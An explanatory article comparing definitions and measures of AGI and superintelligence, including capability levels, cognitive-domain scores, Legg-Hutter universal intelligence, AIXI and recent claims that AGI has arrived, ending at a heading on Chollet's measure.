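# Defining artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and the role of self-directed improvement

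## What AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across all or nearly all tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in virtually all domains, not just a few. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed machines of both kinds since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly as a distant prospect. That has changed: Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Google DeepMind, where the group works, published the report in June 2026 and has revised it since.)

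Self-improvement is usually discussed alongside AGI and superintelligence. Building AI is one of the tasks people do, so AI that matches people at all tasks could take over the work of improving AI. It might then pass from AGI to superintelligence quickly and without human engineers. Much of the dispute about AGI is about that step.

### Narrow AI, AGI and where the term came from

Narrow AI performs well only in the domain its engineers built it for. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could not even play draughts, or do anything else besides play chess.

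The AI models of 2026 are hard to classify as either narrow or general. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and prove a theorem, which no narrow system could. Yet Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, with weaknesses in continual learning (picking up new skills after training has ended), tasks that involve very long stretches of material, and robust planning. If AI counts as general only when its weakest abilities reach the human level, its strongest abilities will have passed that level long before, so the first AGI will not look much like an average person.

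Two people coined the term AGI independently. The first was Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, who was worried about arms races. He used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that are at least as fast and as complex as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in almost any part of industrial or military work. His examples include managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such systems would not have to be conscious or resemble the brain. Gubrud's definition does not require self-improvement, though he thought human-level systems would probably go on to take part in their own improvement.

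The term spread by another path. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, and had only the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Springer published the book under that title in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. (Legg went on to co-found DeepMind and is one of the researchers behind *From AGI to ASI*.)

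The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used the phrase "strong AI" for much the same thing as AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because its opposite is "weak AI", which is an odd name for a system that plays chess as well as Deep Blue. Philosophers, following John Searle, also used "strong AI" for a different claim, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. Goertzel was never entirely happy with "general" either, because he thought no real system is totally general and each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. So generality comes in degrees, and anyone who defines AGI has to decide how much is enough.

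### Superintelligence

The idea of a machine far more capable than humans is older than the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard compares the machine with the cleverest individual. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good inferred that such a machine could design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion".

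In Good's version, the intelligence explosion starts with a machine far more intelligent than humans. Present-day arguments usually start it at AGI. Good had little reason to care about the difference, because he expected machines to remain at the human level only briefly. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

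The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to establish the word "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used it only for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, and explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect far better than humans at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't specify how the intellect came to exist, so either a computer or a biologically enhanced brain could qualify.

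Bostrom then distinguished three ways in which an intellect could be super.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) gives Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

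A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. The wiki entry *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's condition that their joint performance, across many very general domains, must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system. Corporations are the closest existing example. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because those jobs break down into human-sized pieces that people can do in parallel, as the LessWrong page *are corporations superintelligent* explains. But corporations don't qualify, because Bostrom's condition requires far better performance than any present-day group can achieve. A better example would be millions of copies of a human-level AI, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that such a population would not be superintelligent.

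A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and, according to the entry *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". The standard analogy is the gap between people and other animals. Chimpanzees could not learn algebra even if they had more time or worked in larger groups. Similarly, there may be problems that a better kind of mind could solve but that no number of people could, however long they had.

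The forms of superintelligence suit different jobs. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. It isn't obvious what a tenfold increase in quality would mean. The distinction may matter less in the long run, since Bostrom argued that each form could eventually produce the others (a fast enough mind could spend its extra time designing a better one).

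### The bar in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their definition of superintelligence requires the same generality but far greater ability. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should be at least ten times faster. Even at the low end, it would have about a year to beat 100,000 person-years of expert work.

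The bar compares AI with a large organised group of humans because it is unclear what a fair match between "one AI" and "one human" would be. One system may run as millions of instances at once, as today's language models already do. The humans may also compete as the best individual or as a group of the ideal size, whichever suits the task.

The date keeps the bar fixed, since people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, in the extreme case, the human team could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, and by that standard nothing could ever exceed human ability. Experts with 2010 technology can't build one in ten years.

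DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go and AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, both far better than people can. Genewein and colleagues rule them out because each outperforms people in only one domain, so AlphaGo would still not qualify if it got better at Go.

This is a far higher bar than Good's or Bostrom's. A system that outperformed every individual expert in every field would meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine but could still do worse than ten thousand experts working together. Genewein and colleagues accept that even a system that only matched experts across the board would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. They also considered a stricter test, which a system passes once adding a large group of humans no longer improves its results. They dropped it, partly because it could be much harder to meet if people turn out to work well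 with very advanced AI.

Nobody could run the contest with the experts of 2010, so the bar conveys a sense of scale but can't be used as a measurement. The DeepMind group relies for the underlying idea on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. No computer can calculate it exactly. It serves here to show intelligence as a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are regions far apart, without sharp edges.

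### A level and a route

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps produce better AI, which is then better at producing the next improvement. In the weak sense, people direct the work and AI speeds up parts of it. In the strong sense, called autonomous self-improvement, AI chooses, carries out and judges the improvements with little or no human direction.

According to Genewein and colleagues, weak loops are arguably running already, for example in AI-assisted chip design and the automatic tuning of training settings. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He calls self-improvement strong when the system gets better at improving itself, and weak when it only gets better at its tasks within a fixed method. An AI that overhauled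 its own method of improvement while engineers approved each change would be strong by Yampolskiy's definition but weak by the one based on human direction.

AGI and superintelligence, then, are levels of ability, and self-improvement is one route between them. They are easy to run together, because Good's argument goes from the level to the route in a single sentence. But either can occur without the other. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go from games against itself, with each round of play providing the material for the next. It reached superhuman strength, levelled off, and remained a narrow system throughout. In the other direction, Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and only the last of them depends on AI improving AI:

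- Scaling: developers keep increasing computing power, model size and training data, as they have for the past decade.
- New paradigms: researchers find architectures or ways of learning that differ sharply from today's and perhaps need far less data or energy.
- Collectives of agents: large numbers of AGI systems divide up work and coordinate, so that the group can solve problems beyond any member, much as a research institute can.
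- Recursive improvement: AI speeds up AI research and development, or takes it over entirely, and each better system speeds up the work on the next.

These routes can all be followed at once, and progress on one may help the others. Some are much easier to forecast than others. Researchers can extrapolate from the historical record of scaling, but there is no such record for recursive improvement, which Genewein and colleagues think could produce explosive growth, taper off quickly, or do anything in between. If it did taper off, superintelligence might still arrive by one of the other routes. Even if an AI contributes heavily to designing its successor, that does not show that it is an AGI.

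### Where the views part

Researchers disagree on what counts as general. Gubrud defined it as the ability to replace people wherever work needs a human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, similarly defines AGI mainly by the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other researchers care more about how well a system learns something new than about what it can do now.

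The choice of definition has large effects on forecasts. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training who use the same data and definition often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

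People also disagree about whether self-direction is decisive. If Good was right about an intelligence explosion, the moment when AI takes over its own development matters more than any score on a test of general ability, and it may come before AI is general at all. Those who doubt this expect people to keep running AI research with steadily better tools, in which case there may be no such moment.

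Lawmakers need a threshold that regulators can apply to an actual product, and a contest against ten thousand experts using 2010 computers doesn't provide one. A law could base the threshold on a system's level of ability or on the process of self-improvement. It could instead use something easier to check, such as what people use the system for.

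## The view that AGI means matching humans at all tasks

The most common definition of AGI is an AI that can do everything people do, as well as they do it. This definition doesn't depend on how the AI works inside, whether it is conscious, or whether it could improve itself.

The main attraction of this view is that anyone can check the results. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions for Google DeepMind in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) and concluded that a usable one has to be about capabilities rather than processes. One of the nine, Searle's "strong AI", requires a real mind. Nobody could apply a definition of AGI that required consciousness, because there is no agreed method for testing whether a machine is conscious. Gubrud's 1997 definition instead required AI to rival the brain in complexity and speed, but language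 models have become very capable without learning the way people do, so likeness to a brain doesn't seem to be necessary.

Defining AGI by tasks also puts the threshold near the point where AGI starts to matter, because wages and military strength both depend on who, or what, can do the work. An employer thinking of replacing a bookkeeper needs to know whether the software keeps the books correctly and what it costs. An army thinking of replacing its logistics officers needs to know much the same.

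The weak point of this view is that nobody can test every task. Evaluators have to use a sample, often exams written for people, and assume that the result carries over to other tasks, as it usually does for people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine that does well on such an exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could.

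### Choices hidden in the definition

People who agree that AGI means matching humans at all tasks can still disagree about whether a given system does so.

Some definitions of AGI include physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. According to Mitchell, the common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Morris and colleagues think that physical skill makes a system more general, but they don't require it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality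 that gives sensorimotor ability half the weight, so software with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50%.

It also matters which humans the AI has to match. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues compare the AI only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its written English against people who are literate and fluent in English. The gap between these two baselines can be very large. Most adults can't program at all, so an AI that could barely code would beat the median adult at programming and still be far worse than the median programmer.

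Cost and speed also matter. An AI that did a lawyer's work at ten times the lawyer's fee would match the lawyer in ability but would replace very few lawyers. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They would measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

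Finally, it isn't obvious what counts as one AI. A company might have one model that proves theorems and another that drives cars, and together they might cover many tasks even though each is narrow. Even a single model usually comes with tools and other software around it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because that is what people use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model will seem more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator.

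### How the main definitions settle them

The best-known definition comes from the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like the fact that this is neutral about mechanism and that economic value offers a possible yardstick. But some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. A capable system may also produce no economic value for legal or social reasons, so Morris and colleagues would rather ask what it could do if someone deployed it. (The charter doesn't rule out physical work. They suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.)

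Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, has a more basic objection to the charter. Johnson says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If so, a change in the labour market could make an unchanged system count as AGI.

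Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, "high-level machine intelligence". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt. An earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked respondents to imagine machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

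Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a scale. Above a level 0 for ordinary software, they have five levels:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult (the 50th percentile).
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

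To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it can be much better at some of them. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, so they classed it as Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI comes closest to what most people have meant by the term, and they place OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional. They define superintelligence as a general system at the Superhuman level. That standard is far lower than the one in *From AGI to ASI*, which pits a system against tens of thousands of experts.

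| Definition | Tasks | Humans to match | Cost | One system or many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Open | Open | Open ("systems") |
| High-level machine intelligence, in Grace and colleagues | Every task, unless being human is an advantage in itself | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Open ("machines") |
| The 2019 survey, in *Forecasting AI Progress* | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task in 2019 | Open | Many |
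| Competent AGI, in Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Median adult with the skill | Open | One |

The levels define the human comparison more precisely than the tasks. Scientific American noted that Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say how many a system must master to count as general. The levels also have only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, which grades generality by the number and variety of tasks a system can do. Without a list of tasks, two people could use the levels to rate the same model differently.

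### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It includes a list of tasks, taken from the tests that psychologists give to people.

The list rests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of research on how results from different mental tests correlate. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and the theory explains this with a hierarchy that has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks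 and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. They adapt the rest into ten domains that count for 10% each, and a system needs 100% to qualify as an AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
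| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, because it did not retain what it had learned from one interaction to the next. Users often don't notice because they can paste a large amount of text into a single conversation for the model to use. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the gap and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. They also regard search tools as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable recall of facts.

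These scores date from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues still list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, and no 2026 models, so the 57% doesn't show how far today's models are from AGI.

Human abilities may also be the wrong standard. Psychologists derived the ten domains by studying how people differ, and Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for artificial systems, which may also have abilities that people lack. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea of general intelligence, "artificial or natural", arguing that different problems need different abilities and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

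### What an average hides

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the ten domains but objects to taking the arithmetic mean of their scores. Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by ten) is 90%, but its geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the tenth root) is 0. Unlike the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean lets strength in some domains make up for total failure in another.

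Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total score of 90% but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile that gives the system's percentile among the people tested on each of ten faculties, without a total.

Fourati keeps a single number but makes it stricter. Both averages belong to a family called generalised means. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, then

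$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

When p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. The system with nine perfect scores gets 90% at p = 1, 81% at p = ½, and 0 when p is 0 or less. Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

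Fourati defends the lower figures partly by pointing out that they are close to results on hard reasoning benchmarks. For instance, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a model solves is a different quantity from an average over cognitive domains, and a different benchmark would have matched different figures.

The result also depends on how zero scores are handled, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would give about 39%. So the 24% is a good illustration of how uneven GPT-5 was, but I wouldn't read it as a measurement of how far GPT-5 was from AGI.

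A deeper difficulty is that strict averages give odd results for people. A deaf person would score zero for auditory processing, and so zero on the geometric mean, yet nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence. Some gaps severely limit general intelligence and others don't, but a formula that treats the ten domains alike penalizes them equally. The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain, whichever mean they use. The dispute is about how to describe systems that fall short.

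### How wording moves forecasts

Small differences in definition also change when people expect AGI. The best evidence is Grace and colleagues' autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another when the same would be true of every occupation, which they called "full automation of labor". The median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

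Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as also requiring deployment, but Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. They list several possible reasons why the groups' answers differed. Some respondents may have overlooked that instruction, "occupation" may bring physical work to mind, or the second group may have been influenced by first thinking through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. They don't know which explanation is right.

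The forecasts also depended on the form of the question. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and others gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. For the "every task" milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

These forecasts are now dated. The respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those with a Millennium Prize. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. OpenAI said that an internal model generated the proposed proof and that the company then used another model to formalise and verify it (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Outside experts had yet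 to examine it. The survey was still the most recent large-scale one in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, who also found that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power had moved to the 2030s.

### A definition with money attached

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, also included a definition of AGI. The contract gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, and a clause said those rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording over time in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

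The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle a dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test: OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is easier to apply, but profit is a poor sign of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

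In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they said the definition and the process had not changed. They amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026, before the panel had to rule on anything. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that the amendment also lets OpenAI sell its services through any cloud provider.

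### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the clause ended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to the AGI Society, neither gave a definition or a test. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer had a contractual trigger, and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

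ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the goal and the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The choice between testing a model and testing a whole system therefore changes the score by 37 points. Under the rule that Burnell and colleagues propose, it is reasonable to treat the higher figure as Astra's real score, provided that customers get the same software.

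ARC Prize nevertheless said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of human intelligence. Walsh would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If AGI means matching humans at all tasks, a few such failures would refute the claim that Astra is AGI, but Walsh didn't name one. Physical examples are easy to think of, but most current definitions of AGI exclude physical tasks.

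Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the most carefully argued case that AGI is already here. He holds that it arrived with the first large language models, so his case doesn't depend on Astra. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from ability. He describes the early language models as general but not very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including many that nobody trained it for.

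This is a reasonable account of "general", but it drops the requirement to match humans. In 2023, Morris and colleagues responded to an earlier version of the argument that a system that is unreliable at coding or mathematics isn't yet performing well enough, however wide its range. They and Agüera y Arcas largely agreed about what that year's models could do, but he called the models AGI and they called them Emerging AGI.

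The dispute over the models of 2026 is partly factual, because nobody has run the full comparison with people that would settle it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems of 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because their abilities are so uneven. Astra may do much better, but its published results cover only some of the abilities in that standard. Testing it against the charter's definition would require comparing it with human workers across most of the economy. Brockman's claim could be right on a lenient reading of "most tasks", but the public evidence doesn't establish it for all tasks.

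Some researchers wouldn't call a system AGI even if it matched humans at every task. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the entire internet first. He said it would be far more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Bach objects to how much today's models need to acquire their abilities, which a list of the tasks they can do doesn't show.

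## The view that generality is the ability to learn

Bach's objection draws on an old idea in psychology, that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills, regardless of the skills a person already has. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". A young child fails at most things an adult can do but learns quickly, so the child looks very intelligent by this definition but unintelligent if judged by existing skills.

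Testing a system on a list of tasks mostly measures the skills it already has. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, illustrates this with chess. If someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. A test of ordinary chess would not measure this adaptability and would rank Deep Blue first.

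Task lists also measure AI against people, and it isn't obvious why they should. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, loses to programs that aren't very hard to write. Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. A list of human tasks also leaves out useful things that people can't do at all.

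### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to people, animals and programs without favouring any of them. They began by defining intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, someone tosses two coins over and over, and the agent earns a dollar whenever it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

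They define the universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything it has seen and done so far and gives its next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards can never add up to more than 1.
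- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to be in the language of one particular computer, the reference machine.

The formula has no term for learning, but learning matters because the same agent has to face every environment without being told which one it is in.

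The factor 2 to the minus K halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

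Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of 1 bit and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8.

| | Reward in the 1-bit environment | Reward in the 3-bit environment | Υ | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.0125 = 0.4625 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 + 0.1125 = 0.3625 | 0.7 |

Agent A scores higher even though it fails almost completely in the more complex environment. Even a perfect reward there would raise Agent B's total only to 0.375, still below Agent A's. An environment's weight falls quickly as its description gets longer, and a single environment with a 30-bit description has a weight of less than a billionth.

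*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports the common criticism that this weighting uses the length of an environment's description where it should use difficulty. The rules of chess are short, for example, but playing well is hard. Conversely, Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They chose complexity anyway because they wanted to reward agents for assuming that the world is simple, which is unrelated to how hard it is to earn rewards in it.

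The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Suppose that in another programming language the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 1. Agent A's score falls to 0.1625 and agent B's rises to 0.5125, so the ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter answer that any universal computer can run programs written for any other if it has an interpreter. Switching machines therefore lengthens a description by at most the length of the interpreter, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But a difference of even 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the machine by a rule, such as taking the one with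 the fewest internal states. That would make the score definite, but it wouldn't show that description length on that machine is the right measure of simplicity.

### AIXI and the ceiling on intelligence

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had devised a few years earlier. It works as follows:

1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, with a starting probability that halves for each bit of description.
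2. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation gain and the others lose.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by their current probabilities.

AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. It tries unfamiliar actions when the information they provide would increase its expected future reward, and stops exploring once its uncertainty is low enough. A specialised program can still outperform it in a particular environment, but no agent can achieve a higher weighted average reward across all environments.

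Nobody can build AIXI, because K isn't computable. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever, and no general method can determine this. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) cites this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason nobody can calculate Υ exactly either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a version of Υ for testing real agents, but it still needs a reference machine.

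AIXI implies that superintelligence has an upper limit. No machine can have a higher Υ than AIXI, and none can learn from less data on average over the same environments. So a superintelligence would still have to gather evidence, some of which takes time. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living things or economies can go no faster than the processes they study, unless someone can simulate those processes accurately enough.

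The theory doesn't establish how far below this ceiling people are, or how close a real machine could get. Some programs approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. The ceiling is compatible both with machines far more intelligent than people and with machines that level off much sooner.

AIXI isn't a perfect ideal even in theory. It considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so it can't represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for other universal agents.

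### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

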